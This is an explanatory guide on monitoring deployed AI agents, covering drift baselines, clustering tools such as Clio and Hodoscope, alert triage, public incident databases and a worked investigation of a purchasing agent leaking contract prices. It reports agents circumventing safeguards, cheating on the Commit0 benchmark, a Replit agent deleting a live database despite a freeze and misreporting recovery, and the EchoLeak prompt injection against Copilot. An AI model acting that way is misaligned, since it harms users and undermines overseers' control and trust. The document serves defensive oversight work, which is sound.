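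OpenAI suspended access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and trained this model to remember them better. It then added a monitor that follows the whole run and can pause it and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue. OpenAI also made it easier for users to see what the model had done.

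OpenAI checked these safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It then restored limited internal access and, several weeks later, reported no serious circumvention since.

This is good evidence that limited, monitored use can reveal failures that tests miss. It is weaker evidence that the new monitor works, because OpenAI gives no detection or false-alarm rates. OpenAI also acknowledges that a replayed model may not repeat its earlier behaviour. And since the replays used failures OpenAI already knew about, they don't test whether the monitor would recognise a new kind.

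OpenAI's severity ratings are also open to question. In one case it rated low-severity, the model issued a command that would have stopped every process it was allowed to stop on the machine, and only a time-out prevented this. A deployer should record such an event as a near miss.

### Comparing an agent with its own past

A deployer can also look for change without deciding in advance which changes would be harmful. It first records a baseline of how often the agent uses each tool, how long its runs last, and which action tends to follow which, using a period when people have checked the agent's work. It then compares new runs with the baseline. If the purchasing agent used to place two orders with the same supplier for 1% of requests and now does so for 4%, somebody should find out why.

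It is hard to decide how large a change in behaviour should raise an alert, because even an unchanged agent varies from week to week. *Recursive Governance* (2026) estimates how much variation chance alone would produce and uses this to set a threshold. It then divides each agent's measured drift by the threshold, and a score above 1 raises an alert. In a simulation with 100 runs per agent, the ten sound agents scored between roughly 0.6 and 0.9, and the method caught all seven whose behaviour had drifted. With another way of setting the threshold, three of the sound agents scored above 1.2 and would have raised false alarms. Real agents may be harder to assess than simulated ones because they also face seasonal demand, new suppliers and changing staff.

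According to Rao and colleagues, participants in NIST's workshops named setting baselines and thresholds as a gap in current practice. For a single agent, the main danger is that the baseline already contains the problem. If the purchasing agent had been leaking quotes since its first day, leaking quotes would count as normal. A baseline that updates automatically every week can also absorb a slow change without triggering an alert. It is safer to keep the baseline fixed and replace it only after somebody has reviewed the agent's current behaviour.

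### Grouping activity to find unexpected patterns

Tamkin and colleagues describe Clio, an early Anthropic tool for finding patterns that nobody had thought to look for in chat conversations. A model first answers a few questions about each conversation, such as what task the user wanted done, leaving out private details. Software then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for answers with similar meanings, and groups answers whose embeddings are close. A model gives each group a title and summary and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so an analyst can browse a few dozen broad subjects and open any that look odd.

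Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of analysing 100,000 conversations with Clio at $48.81. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics were known, Clio reconstructed the categories with 94% accuracy.

In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop. The company had tested it but did not expect to have anticipated every risk, so it ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude was using a computer. Tamkin and colleagues say that staff used the results to refine safeguards and act against accounts that broke the rules, but they do not say which new harms staff found. They do describe a case from ordinary chats, in which Clio grouped many accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts turned out to be part of a coordinated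 spam operation.

Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can't find a single rare event, however serious. Tamkin and colleagues also warn that it can't prove that a behaviour is absent. It can miss small patterns too, because it normally discards groups with few users or conversations to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from summaries like Clio's, gives a group of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that would be removed. Anthropic lifts this restriction for safety investigations and lets only a few authorised staff see the results. A deployer that does the same should treat the summaries as confidential.

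### Clio's successors for agents

Sorting agents' runs by subject can miss harmful behaviour, because an agent can do something harmful while working on an ordinary task. For example, "buys office furniture" describes both an honest run and one in which the agent split orders. Newer tools therefore group individual steps instead of whole runs.

Dar's system, Taxi, computes an embedding for every step and uses the embeddings to group the steps. A language model is given only a small sample from each group, to name it. Engineers can then search the full text of the steps, and periodic reports list surprising behaviour in recent runs. In the simplest version, new steps go into the nearest existing group, so a new kind of behaviour can go unnoticed in an old category. Dar acknowledges this weakness, and also that Taxi doesn't yet handle systems of several agents without extra work. His main report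 gives no detection rates.

Hodoscope, the tool built by Zhong and colleagues, looks for actions that are common in one group of runs and uncommon in others. It summarises each action in general terms, so that two searches in different software projects look alike, and places the summaries on a map where similar actions are close together. At each point on the map it calculates

difference = density of this group's actions − average density of the other groups' actions.

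A reviewer then reads a few actions from where the two groups differ most. For the purchasing agent, the groups could be the runs before and after a model update. If order-splitting began with the update, paired orders would form a cluster only in the runs after it.

Zhong and colleagues tested the tool on more than 63,000 actions from three coding benchmarks. The tool exposed a fault in one of them, Commit0, that nobody had reported. Agents were supposed to rewrite code that had been removed, but the original was still in the project's history, and some copied it. After the benchmark's maintainers closed this loophole, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each dropped by about 12 percentage points.

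They also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read, on average, before reaching the first confirmed case:

| Benchmark | In Hodoscope's order | In random order |
|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 29 |

These figures come from benchmarks in which the misbehaviour was fairly common (1.1% of actions on ImpossibleBench). Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour confined to a single run may not form a visible cluster, and that the method loses much of its advantage if all groups misbehave equally. A reviewer still has to decide whether an unusual action is harmful, since a new model may simply work differently.

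When a reviewer finds a new kind of misconduct, describing it to the monitor that reads whole runs can make detection better or worse. Zhong and colleagues gave monitors six examples from ImpossibleBench. With the threshold set so that 5% of honest runs raised false alarms, the older model GPT-4.1 improved from catching 36% of the cheating to 44%, but GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger monitor, fell from 86% to 58%. They suggest that the examples may have made it focus on particular tricks. A firm should therefore test a monitor again each time it adds a description.

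### Reading runs at random

Choosing runs at random doesn't depend on anyone's idea of what looks suspicious, so reading them is a good way to find faults that are common but unnoticed. Within a quarter, for example, the trading firm's 15 random runs a week will probably include a fault that affects one run in 100. Random reading is a poor way to look for rare harm, though. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one run in 10,000, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 runs, which would take 3,000 hours.

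Random reading also gives a rough check on the other methods. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 runs that no monitor flagged and finds nothing wrong. Up to about 1% of the unflagged runs could still be harmful, or 10,000 in a million. This result is weak, but it is better than assuming that unflagged runs are safe.

Whoever reads an agent's logs needs to know the work the agent does. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* recommends that experts in the agent's field read them regularly. If an agent split a purchase of 24 identical desks into two orders, someone from purchasing would wonder why, while a software engineer might see only two successful tool calls.

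### Building fresh tests from real tasks

The methods so far all examine what the agent does after it has done it. A deployer can also take real tasks from its logs, change some details and run them in a closed copy of its systems. For the order of 24 desks, testers could bring the deadline forward, make the approver unavailable or change the supplier's delivery terms. The agent will eventually encounter ordinary changes like these.

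*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) automates this search for agents that operate computers. A program repeatedly varies a harmless instruction, using the agent's behaviour to choose each new variation while keeping the instruction realistic and harmless. It found hundreds of harmful unintended behaviours in agents based on models including Claude 4.5 Haiku and Opus. Variations that triggered harmful behaviour in one agent also triggered it in others.

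These results show what can happen but not how often it does, because the program was searching for instructions that cause harm. After finding a harmful case, the deployer should search its logs for similar real runs. The tests are also limited by running in a closed copy, so they can't show, for example, how a real supplier would react to a strange email.

### Comparing complaints as drug regulators do

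Drug regulators face a similar problem, since trials before approval are too small to reveal every side effect. After approval, regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. These reports don't show how many people took the drug without trouble, so regulators can't calculate from them how often an effect occurs. They can, however, compare the share of one drug's reports that mention the effect with its share for all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is

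(reports of the effect for this drug ÷ all reports for this drug) ÷ (reports of the effect for other drugs ÷ all reports for other drugs).

A common rule of thumb is to investigate when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistical test suggests the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

The same calculation works for complaints about agents. In this invented example, a firm has received 80 complaints about its purchasing agent and 1,200 about its other 39 agents:

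| Complaint | Purchasing agent | Other agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity or amount | 32 (40%) | 240 (20%) | 2.0 |
| Slow or missing reply | 20 (25%) | 600 (50%) | 0.5 |
| Passed on confidential information | 6 (7.5%) | 18 (1.5%) | 5.0 |
| Anything else | 22 (27.5%) | 342 (28.5%) | 1.0 |

The purchasing agent drew six complaints about confidential information. If these made up the same share of its complaints as they do for the other agents, the firm would expect only one or two, and the chance of getting six or more would be about 1 in 700. The six would be easy to overlook beside the 32 complaints about wrong quantities, but the higher share of wrong quantities probably has an innocent explanation, since most of the other agents don't handle quantities.

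The calculation uses complaints, not runs, so a ratio of 5 doesn't mean that the purchasing agent leaks information five times as often. A rise in other complaints can also hide the signal. If a slow server caused 120 more complaints about late replies from the purchasing agent, the six leaks would make up 3% of its complaints and the ratio would fall to 2, although the agent was leaking as much as before.

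Agents differ from drugs in ways that make these ratios less reliable. A regulator can compare one drug with thousands of others that mostly have different ingredients, but a firm's agents may all use the same model. If an update makes all 40 agents leak information, the share of complaints about leaks rises for every agent and the ratios stay close to 1. An agent's model, tools and memory also change, while a drug's ingredients stay the same, so the firm should calculate the ratio separately for each major version. Each calculation then uses fewer complaints, which makes the result less certain.

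Somebody also has to create the category "passed on confidential information" before anyone can count such incidents. Drug regulators use a large standard vocabulary of symptoms, but Sidhu and colleagues found no agreed way to classify AI incidents. Grouping the text of complaints by meaning, as Clio does with conversations, could suggest categories that the complaint form lacks.

A deployer has a great advantage over a drug regulator because it can follow up a high ratio by counting the leaks in its logs.

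### When most alerts are false

Suppose a deployer's agents complete 1,000,000 runs, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor catches 95% of the harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It raises 95 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are correct. At six minutes per alert, people would need about 1,009 hours to review all 10,094.

Harmless runs are so much more common than harmful ones that even a small false-alarm rate produces most of the monitor's alerts. At the 5% false-alarm rate that Zhong and colleagues used to compare monitors, the same million runs would produce almost 50,000 false alarms, which would take about 5,000 hours to review.

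One remedy is to rank the alerts and read the highest first. Another is to have a second monitor check every alert before a person sees it, perhaps using a more capable model or extra information such as the order records. The table assumes that the top 1,000 alerts contain 80 of the 95 real ones, and that a second monitor keeps 80% of the real alerts and 5% of the false ones:

| Method | Alerts people read | Harmful runs found | Hours |
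|---|---|---|---|
| Read every alert | 10,094 | 95 | 1,009 |
| Read the top 1,000 | 1,000 | 80 | 100 |
| Add a second monitor | 576 | 76 | 58 |

Both methods cut the workload by at least 90% but miss some harmful runs. Ranking leaves 15 of them among the 9,094 alerts that nobody reads. Alerts should be ranked by possible damage as well as the monitor's confidence, so that an uncertain alert about a large payment comes before a near-certain one about a rude email. A monitor may also give low scores to new kinds of behaviour, which is another reason to sample the alerts that nobody would otherwise read.

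The second monitor helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If both use the same model and read the same log, they may wrongly flag the same harmless runs. If the second monitor confirmed half of the false alarms instead of 5%, people would have to read about 5,076 alerts, which would take 508 hours. The deployer should measure this rate on real alerts before relying on the second monitor to save reading time.

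The 95% detection rate applies only to the kinds of harm the monitor was tested on. If another 20 runs caused a kind of harm nobody had described, the monitor might flag none of them, and neither ranking nor a second review would find them. A deployer that spends all its reading time on alerts will probably never see those runs, so it should set aside some hours for reading randomly chosen runs and looking through groups of unusual actions.

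## Using public incident databases

An organisation's records cover only its own agents. Public databases of AI incidents describe what has gone wrong elsewhere, so the organisation can check whether the same thing could happen with its agents. These databases are a poor guide to how often agents fail, because they contain only incidents that someone made public and the database's compilers then found.

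### What each database counts

The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects cases in which an AI system appears to have caused, or nearly caused, harm. According to *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025), its reports come from the media, academic literature and government investigations, and people sort them by hand. The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incident and Controversy repository (AIAAIC) also includes public controversies about AI systems. Wang, Zhu and colleagues counted 2,249 records in AIAAIC and 1,505 in AIID on 17 June 2026 (*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, 2026).

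The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that automatically groups news articles and uses AI to write the summaries and labels. It covers hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, as well as incidents. Some entries are not about a particular event. For example, the summary of the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) describes what agents do in general, without naming a company or agent.

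The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) runs a tracker that classifies AIID's incidents by cause, type of risk and other categories. MIT says it does this with a pipeline built on a language model. The tracker is useful for sorting incidents, but it adds none of its own, so it has the same gaps as AIID.

Three newer databases cover only agents. The news site ITWeb reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted files, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. The other two are the Agent Incident Registry and the Agent Incident Ledger.

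| Database | One record is | Source of reports | Size | What it records about agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | A case of harm or near harm | Media, research, governments | 1,505 (June 2026) | Autonomy, as an optional label |
| OECD monitor | An incident or hazard | News articles | Over 14,000 | Level of autonomy and type of task |
| AIAAIC | An incident or controversy | Public sources | 2,249 (June 2026) | Name of the system; a tag for agents |
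| MIT tracker | An AIID incident with new labels | AIID | Depends on AIID | Nothing specific to agents |
| Vienna database | An incident involving an autonomous agent | ITWeb gives none | 30 | Kind of action |
| Agent Incident Registry | An event, attack campaign or security flaw | 17 kinds of public source | 487 (September 2026) | Who acted, autonomy, trigger, safeguard, harm |
| Agent Incident Ledger | A harmful action the operator did not intend | Public reports | 59 (October 2026) | Time to disclosure; details disclosed |

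The OECD figure comes from Globaïa's *Real-world incident record*, which also credits AIID with more than 5,000 entries. That is probably a count of reports, since AIID can attach several to one incident. Totals from merged databases are even harder to interpret. ai-incidents.eu started with 25,824 records from seven collections, and Heute's *Wenn KI versagt* warns that several of them may describe the same event. One record can also cover several events. ITWeb mentions that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms, which one compiler might count as 53 incidents and another as one.

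### Finding the records about agents

Most records in the general databases don't involve agents. Of the 346 incidents that AIID recorded in 2025, 179 involved fake voices, videos or images of real people, according to Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT's presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026). Searching for the word "agent" misses relevant records, because many reports give only a product's name.

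Wang and colleagues searched AIID and AIAAIC for the names of 98 agent products, for the databases' own "agentic" tag, and for "agent" or "bot" in the title. After removing duplicates and unsuitable cases, they had 695 incidents. They then checked a random sample of 280 records their search had not returned and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, or a quarter of the estimated total. Their definition of an agent is also broad. In 453 of the 695 incidents, a person took part in every contribution the system made, as in an ordinary chat. The other 242 involve systems that resemble the agents a deployer has to track.

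Searching more than one database is worthwhile. Wang and colleagues compared 20 AIAAIC incidents and 16 AIID incidents with "agent" in their titles, and only six were in both. Searching AIID alone would have missed 14 of the 30 distinct incidents.

### How the Agent Incident Registry was compiled

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) draws on 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, researchers' reports, court records and the press. The search found 602 candidate records, many of which described the same events. A curator checked each proposed match and merged 115 duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 5 September 2026.

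Each record has a permanent number, a source that the compilers retrieved and a sentence quoted from that source. They set aside another 52 leads because they couldn't retrieve a source. The quotations show that somebody made each claim, but the compilers did not investigate the events. One person assigned or settled the labels, and a second checked all 487 records while seeing those labels. Having two people label the records separately would have better shown how reliable the labels are.

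The registry separates actual harm from demonstrations. In June 2025, for instance, researchers showed that a specially written email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data. Kumar and colleagues count this as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. They also record how each event became public:

| Route to disclosure | What it covers | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
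| In the wild | Attacks and attempted attacks that somebody observed | 110 | 92 |
| Safety failure | Failures that no attacker triggered | 92 | 87 |
| Responsible disclosure | Flaws or threats in products, reported by researchers or vendors | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | Tests by researchers of what an attack could do | 86 | 3 |

Some of these events involved physical machines without generative AI, and in others a person acted on an AI system's advice. In 336 records, a generative system itself took the action, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm.

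### Why 24% is not a failure rate

The registry's 336 records, like reports of a drug's side effects, leave out cases where nothing went wrong, so a deployer cannot use the 24% figure to estimate how likely its own agent is to do harm.

The percentage of records involving harm mostly reflects how many demonstrations the compilers collected. Attacks and safety failures account for 94 of the 336 records, and 78 of those 94 involved harm. The other 242 are disclosures and research demonstrations, three of which involved harm. If the compilers had added another 100 harmless demonstrations, the percentage would have fallen from 24% to 19% even if no deployed agent had become safer.

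A single prolific source can also change the share. Without the records from one independent research site, it rises to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it rises to 40%. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) describes the Orca AI Incident Archive, which has different rules and in which 127 of 354 records, or 36%, involve confirmed harm. If none of that archive's 70 records about policy involved harm, leaving them out would raise its share to 45%.

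### Why the figures for autonomy are misleading

Among the same 336 records, harm occurred in 8% of those about assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous systems. This difference alone does not show that giving an agent more autonomy makes harm nearly seven times as likely.

The figures that Kumar and colleagues publish for each route suggest another explanation:

| Autonomy shown in the event | Records | With harm | Attacks and safety failures only | With harm |
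|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 | 6 |
| Needs approval for important actions | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 | 2 |
| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 | 40 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 | 30 |

Most records about assistants describe flaws or demonstrations, while more than half of those about fully autonomous systems describe attacks and failures in the field. Among field events alone, the share involving harm is high at every level of autonomy, at six out of seven for assistants and 30 out of 33 for fully autonomous systems.

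This doesn't show that autonomy is harmless either. Autonomous agents may have more field events in the registry because they fail more often, and comparing only field events would hide that. To find out, an analyst would need to know how many runs agents made at each level of autonomy and compare agents doing similar work. A deployer thinking of removing an approval step has to rely on other evidence, such as its own records of what approvers have refused.

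### What the InjecAgent tests leave out

The registry is more useful for checking whether a set of safety tests covers the ways agents are known to fail. Kumar and colleagues tried this with InjecAgent, which tests whether an agent obeys commands hidden in material it reads. Its 1,054 cases pair each of 17 tools that a user might give an agent with each of 62 attacks.

All of those cases contain an attacker's instruction, so the test set covers none of the registry's 92 safety failures without an attacker. Nearly half of the 92 involve physical machines without generative AI. A generative agent acted in 38 others, and 34 of those did harm. The 92 failures include destructive commands and an agent publishing something nobody had asked it to publish.

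InjecAgent also covers only three of the twelve parts of agent systems that the registry distinguishes, corresponding to office assistants, browser agents and coding agents. It leaves out memory and multi-agent systems, among others. InjecAgent is designed to test a particular kind of attack, but a deployer might mistake a good score for general evidence of safety. For example, the purchasing agent could pass all 1,054 cases and still split orders because of a note in its memory.

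Kumar and colleagues suggest testing for failures that involve no attacker by varying the workload, the system state, the permissions and the way the agent recovers from faults. For the purchasing agent, testers could make the ordering tool time out after accepting an order, or withdraw access to the contract archive halfway through a run.

### The Agent Incident Ledger and late disclosure

Manifold Security compiles the Agent Incident Ledger. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that on 30 October 2026 the ledger contained 59 publicly reported incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which agents took harmful actions their operators had not intended. The median time from the agent's first action in an incident to the company's disclosure was 70 days.

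This delay, like the delays that matter for keeping logs, is probably underestimated because incidents that are still undisclosed are left out. Anyone checking databases monthly should therefore search by the date a record was added, since a search for incidents that happened in the past month would miss most of them.

Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and only 12%, or about seven of the 59, gave the exact model and version. A deployer can therefore seldom tell whether it uses the version that failed, and has to compare tools and permissions instead.

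The compilers of both databases work for companies that sell products for securing agents. Kumar and colleagues, of the software company Anaconda, disclose this as a conflict of interest. The public website, *Agent Incident Registry*, belongs to the AI security company Enkrypt AI. Such companies benefit if agents look dangerous, and that could influence which cases the compilers collect and how they label them. This doesn't make the individual cases untrue, but it is another reason to open the original source before acting on a record.

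### What news-based collection leaves out

Reporters tend to hear about failures that are sudden, visible and embarrassing. A deleted database makes the news within days, while an agent that splits orders or leaks a supplier's prices may do so for months without anyone outside the firm knowing. Many business agents work where no customer or journalist sees them. Wang and colleagues warn that public records may over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and cases covered in English, and that failures caught inside organisations rarely appear.

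The databases also contain few near misses, which makes them poor evidence of which safeguards work. In 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources don't show whether a safeguard held.

Comparing databases gives a rough idea of how many incidents they miss. Biologists sometimes estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. The two samples of incidents with "agent" in the title contain 20 and 16 incidents, with 6 in both, so the same method gives an estimate of 20 × 16 ÷ 6, or about 53 incidents, against the 30 found. The method assumes that an incident in one database is no more likely than any other to be in the second. But both databases draw on the press, so a widely reported case will probably be in each, and 53 is likely to be too low. Neither sample includes incidents that nobody made public.

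The number of undisclosed incidents could be very large. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing 'tens of thousands' of security incidents* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents, many of them undisclosed. Some of these come from deliberate internal tests, and the sources may define an incident much more broadly than the registry does, so their figure can't be compared directly with the registry's.

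METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes two cases that companies shared anonymously for an assessment in February and March 2026. METR grades incidents by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop them. It can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to notice or chose not to report. In August 2026, a coalition of more than 120 organisations, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed a shared exchange for incident reports. Participating companies would have to disclose certain mishaps and keep detailed records of them, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026).

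### A monthly review

The keeper of the risk register can do most of this work in half a day a month. They first collect the records added since the last review from the Agent Incident Registry and at least one general database, then remove duplicates. The Orca archive, for example, has 232 records for the first nine months of 2026, or about 26 a month, and 51 for September alone. Skimming 50 records at two minutes each takes 100 minutes.

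The next task is to choose the records that involve agents like the firm's own. Comparing what the agent in each record could do against the tools and credentials in the firm's inventory works better than matching product names, because a firm that has never used Replit may have an agent with the same access to a database. Demonstrations are also worth checking, since a flaw that has harmed nobody yet may exist in a tool the firm uses.

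Perhaps five records will remain. For each one, the keeper opens the original source and lists the conditions that allowed the failure. The owner of the similar agent then checks whether those conditions exist at the firm by inspecting actual permissions or trying the action in a closed copy, rather than answering from memory. This takes half an hour per record, or two and a half hours for five.

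Finally, the keeper adds a risk to the register or revises an existing entry, citing the record's number and linking to its source as evidence. Multiple news stories about one event don't justify raising a likelihood rating. If the conditions don't exist at the firm, the keeper only needs to write a line explaining why, which saves repeating the work when the same case is reported again.

### The Replit database deletion, worked through

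In July 2025, an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a customer's live database even though he had ordered a freeze on changes. The customer, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out the agent. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The OECD and the AI Incident Database (AIID) differ on how bad the loss was. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to permanent data loss. AIID's *Incident 1152* reports that the agent wrongly claimed the deletion could not be reversed, which delayed recovery. The OECD entry also states that the agent invented data to cover up its error, while AIID reports the false data without giving a motive. A reader who relied on the OECD entry alone might focus on preventing deletion and not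 check whether staff can restore a backup without the agent's help.

Suppose the trading firm with 40 agents reviews this case. Its IT department uses a coding agent to maintain the ordering software. The agent's owner checks four conditions:

| Condition in the Replit case | How the owner checks it | What she finds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could delete live data | Looks up the rights of its database account | It uses one account for test and live data |
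| The freeze depended on the agent following instructions | Looks for a technical block | The freeze is a sentence in the prompt |
| No person approved each destructive command | Orders a deletion in a closed copy | The agent deletes the data without asking |
| The agent gave false information about recovery | Asks staff to restore a backup themselves | They succeed, but it takes six hours |

The firm has three of the four conditions and a partial answer to the last. Wang and colleagues explain that the freeze is the most misleading of them because an agent weighs a prohibition in its prompt against its other instructions and can still break it. The keeper adds a risk to the register: "The coding agent deletes live order records during maintenance." The firm gives the agent a separate account that can change only test data. During a freeze, staff remove the account's permission to make any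 changes. The firm treats any attempt by the account to delete live data as the warning sign.

Later cases show why the keeper should revise the entry instead of closing it. In February 2026 a founder wiped out his live systems with a command that ran without a confirmation prompt, and found that his database backups were gone too. According to his timeline in the AI Incident Database, his hosting company found another copy and restored the database about a day later. After reading this, the trading firm would check whether any account that can delete its database can also delete the backups.

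In April, a coding agent at the rental software company PocketOS deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage. No reviewer can read an alert and intervene in nine seconds, so the trading firm should not count its monitor as a safeguard against this risk. It should keep one backup where none of its agents' credentials work.

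According to a July report, an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol deleted an engineer's live database during what was supposed to be local testing. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent system users* lists this incident next to another deletion by the same model. In that case, a second agent reviewing a clean-up misread a folder name and erased most of a user's files. The owner of another coding agent reads both reports. She has given her agent an account for test data only, but an old password for the live database might still be in a settings file on somebody's laptop. She searches the laptops, finds two such passwords and has them changed.

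## Investigating an incident and updating the register

At 10:20 on Wednesday 14 October, a monitor at the trading firm raises an alert about the purchasing agent. The agent has told a furniture supplier by email that a competitor charges €372 for the same desk. That price does not appear in the request or in any quote the agent read during the run.

The reviewer on duty spends six minutes on the alert and finds the price in a confidential contract with another supplier. If the price had come from a public catalogue, he could have closed the alert with a line explaining why. Because it is confidential, the alert is now an incident, and somebody other than the agent's owner has to investigate it.

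### Saving evidence and limiting the agent

The reviewer first saves anything that could change. He suspends automatic deletion of the logs and copies the agent's memory, instructions, settings and tool versions. Copying the memory is urgent because the agent may overwrite a note in its next run, or the owner may delete a bad one, trying to help. He also keeps the calls that safeguards refused, because they show what the agent was trying to do. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend preserving these, as well as the model, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. A deployer that rents its model can only ask the developer to keep that version available.

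If an agent is still doing damage, the reviewer has to limit it without waiting for the copying to finish. Saul advises working out beforehand what can be isolated without breaking production, and what harm would result from doing nothing. Here, the agent could leak more prices by the afternoon if nothing is done, but stopping it would hold up every office order. The reviewer therefore removes its permission to send email and lets it draft messages for a person to send.

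Participants in a NIST workshop warned that isolating a single machine may not stop an agent that can reach several services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. The purchasing agent sends messages to the facilities and invoice agents, so the reviewer also checks whether either of them can write to suppliers.

He then gives the incident two severity ratings. The actual harm, as far as anyone knows, is one price disclosed to one supplier, though nobody can unsend the email. The potential harm is the disclosure of every contract the agent has read. The higher rating should determine how much effort goes into the investigation. Both ratings are based on a single email, so the reviewer schedules a time the next day to rate the incident again.

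### Establishing what happened

The investigator puts the events in order, using records that the agent could not have written where possible:

| Date | Event | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | A supplier lowers its quote after the agent mentions a public catalogue price. The agent saves a note: "Naming a lower price gets a discount" | Activity log, memory history |
| 3, 9 and 17 September | During nightly stock checks, the agent opens about 40 unrelated contracts and saves their prices | Contract archive, memory history |
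| 18 September | The firm limits the agent to contracts that match a current request | Change record |
| 21 September to 13 October | The agent quotes saved prices in nine emails to six suppliers | Mail archive |
| 14 October | A newly installed rule flags a tenth email | Monitor |

The nine earlier emails raise the actual severity. The timeline also explains why the agent was reading contracts, which a reviewer had listed as an unexplained observation in September. Limiting access to the archive stopped the reading, but nobody checked what the agent had already saved.

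A timeline alone doesn't prove that the note of 28 August caused the leaks. The agent might have collected prices without it.

### Three kinds of cause

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes a way to look for the causes of an incident. It draws on fields such as aviation, where investigators trace a chain of causes back from the final mistake.

System factors come from how developers built the agent, and stay the same wherever it runs. They include training data, feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffolding (the software that connects the model to its tools). In April 2025, for example, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even with full access to the model, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined to cause this.

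Contextual factors are the task, tools and information available in a particular use of the agent. For example, a customer-service agent might give generic advice whenever a limit on requests prevents it from looking up a customer's orders.

Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how an agent handles the information it has. Ezell and colleagues divide them into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, without assuming that agents think like people. For example, a coding agent adding Stripe payments to a website may overlook existing code (observation), misunderstand subscriptions and leave out recurring billing (understanding), decide to build its own card form when Stripe offers a safer one (decision-making), or carry out a good plan without handling errors (action).

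A cognitive error comes closest to the incident, but something in the system or the context usually makes it likely. Investigators therefore need several kinds of record:

| Record | Causes it helps to identify |
|---|---|
| System documents, change logs, scaffolding logs | System |
| User requests, outside material the agent read, tool versions, tool errors and stored data | Contextual |
| Written reasoning, responses and actions, timestamps | All three |

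No record in this scheme points only to cognitive errors, so investigators have to infer them from the agent's actions and from its written reasoning, which is not always reliable. "The agent misunderstood" fits almost any incident, so investigators should test that explanation before accepting it.

Ezell and colleagues apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a flaw that let a specially written email make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose private data. The system factor was that Copilot's scaffolding failed to catch the hidden instructions coming in or the confidential data going out. The contextual factor was that an attacker could place text in an inbox Copilot read. The cognitive error may have been a failure to distinguish the hidden command from a user's request, or Copilot may have identified the command as malicious and followed it anyway.

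Microsoft's public advisories don't settle this. The scaffolding logs could show whether a filter examined the hidden text and passed it, or never received it. The model's reasoning might show which of the two cognitive errors occurred. One calls for marking outside text more clearly, and the other for training the model to refuse. Customers can't get most of these records, but they can address the contextual factor by keeping outside email away from an assistant that can read confidential files.

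The paper illustrates its proposed framework with EchoLeak but doesn't test whether it helps investigators find causes more reliably. One test would be to give several investigators the same case file and see whether they identify the same causes. The listed factors also omit decisions by the people around an agent, such as closing an alert too early. A deployer should add these as a fourth kind of cause.

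At the trading firm, the investigator has a candidate of each kind. The scaffolding saves notes that nobody reviews (system), the agent had access to contracts it didn't need (contextual), and it pursued a discount without regard to confidentiality (cognitive). She tests the note in a closed copy of the firm's systems, with the archive access the agent had in early September:

| Condition | Runs in which the agent disclosed a contract price |
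|---|---|
| Note in memory | 13 of 20 |
| Note removed | 0 of 20 |
| Note in memory, plus an instruction not to disclose contract prices | 4 of 20 |

These hypothetical results are strong evidence that the note contributed, and they show that a new instruction would not be enough by itself. They don't prove that removing the note solves the problem, since the true rate without it could still be as high as 14%.

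### Looking elsewhere and classifying the risk

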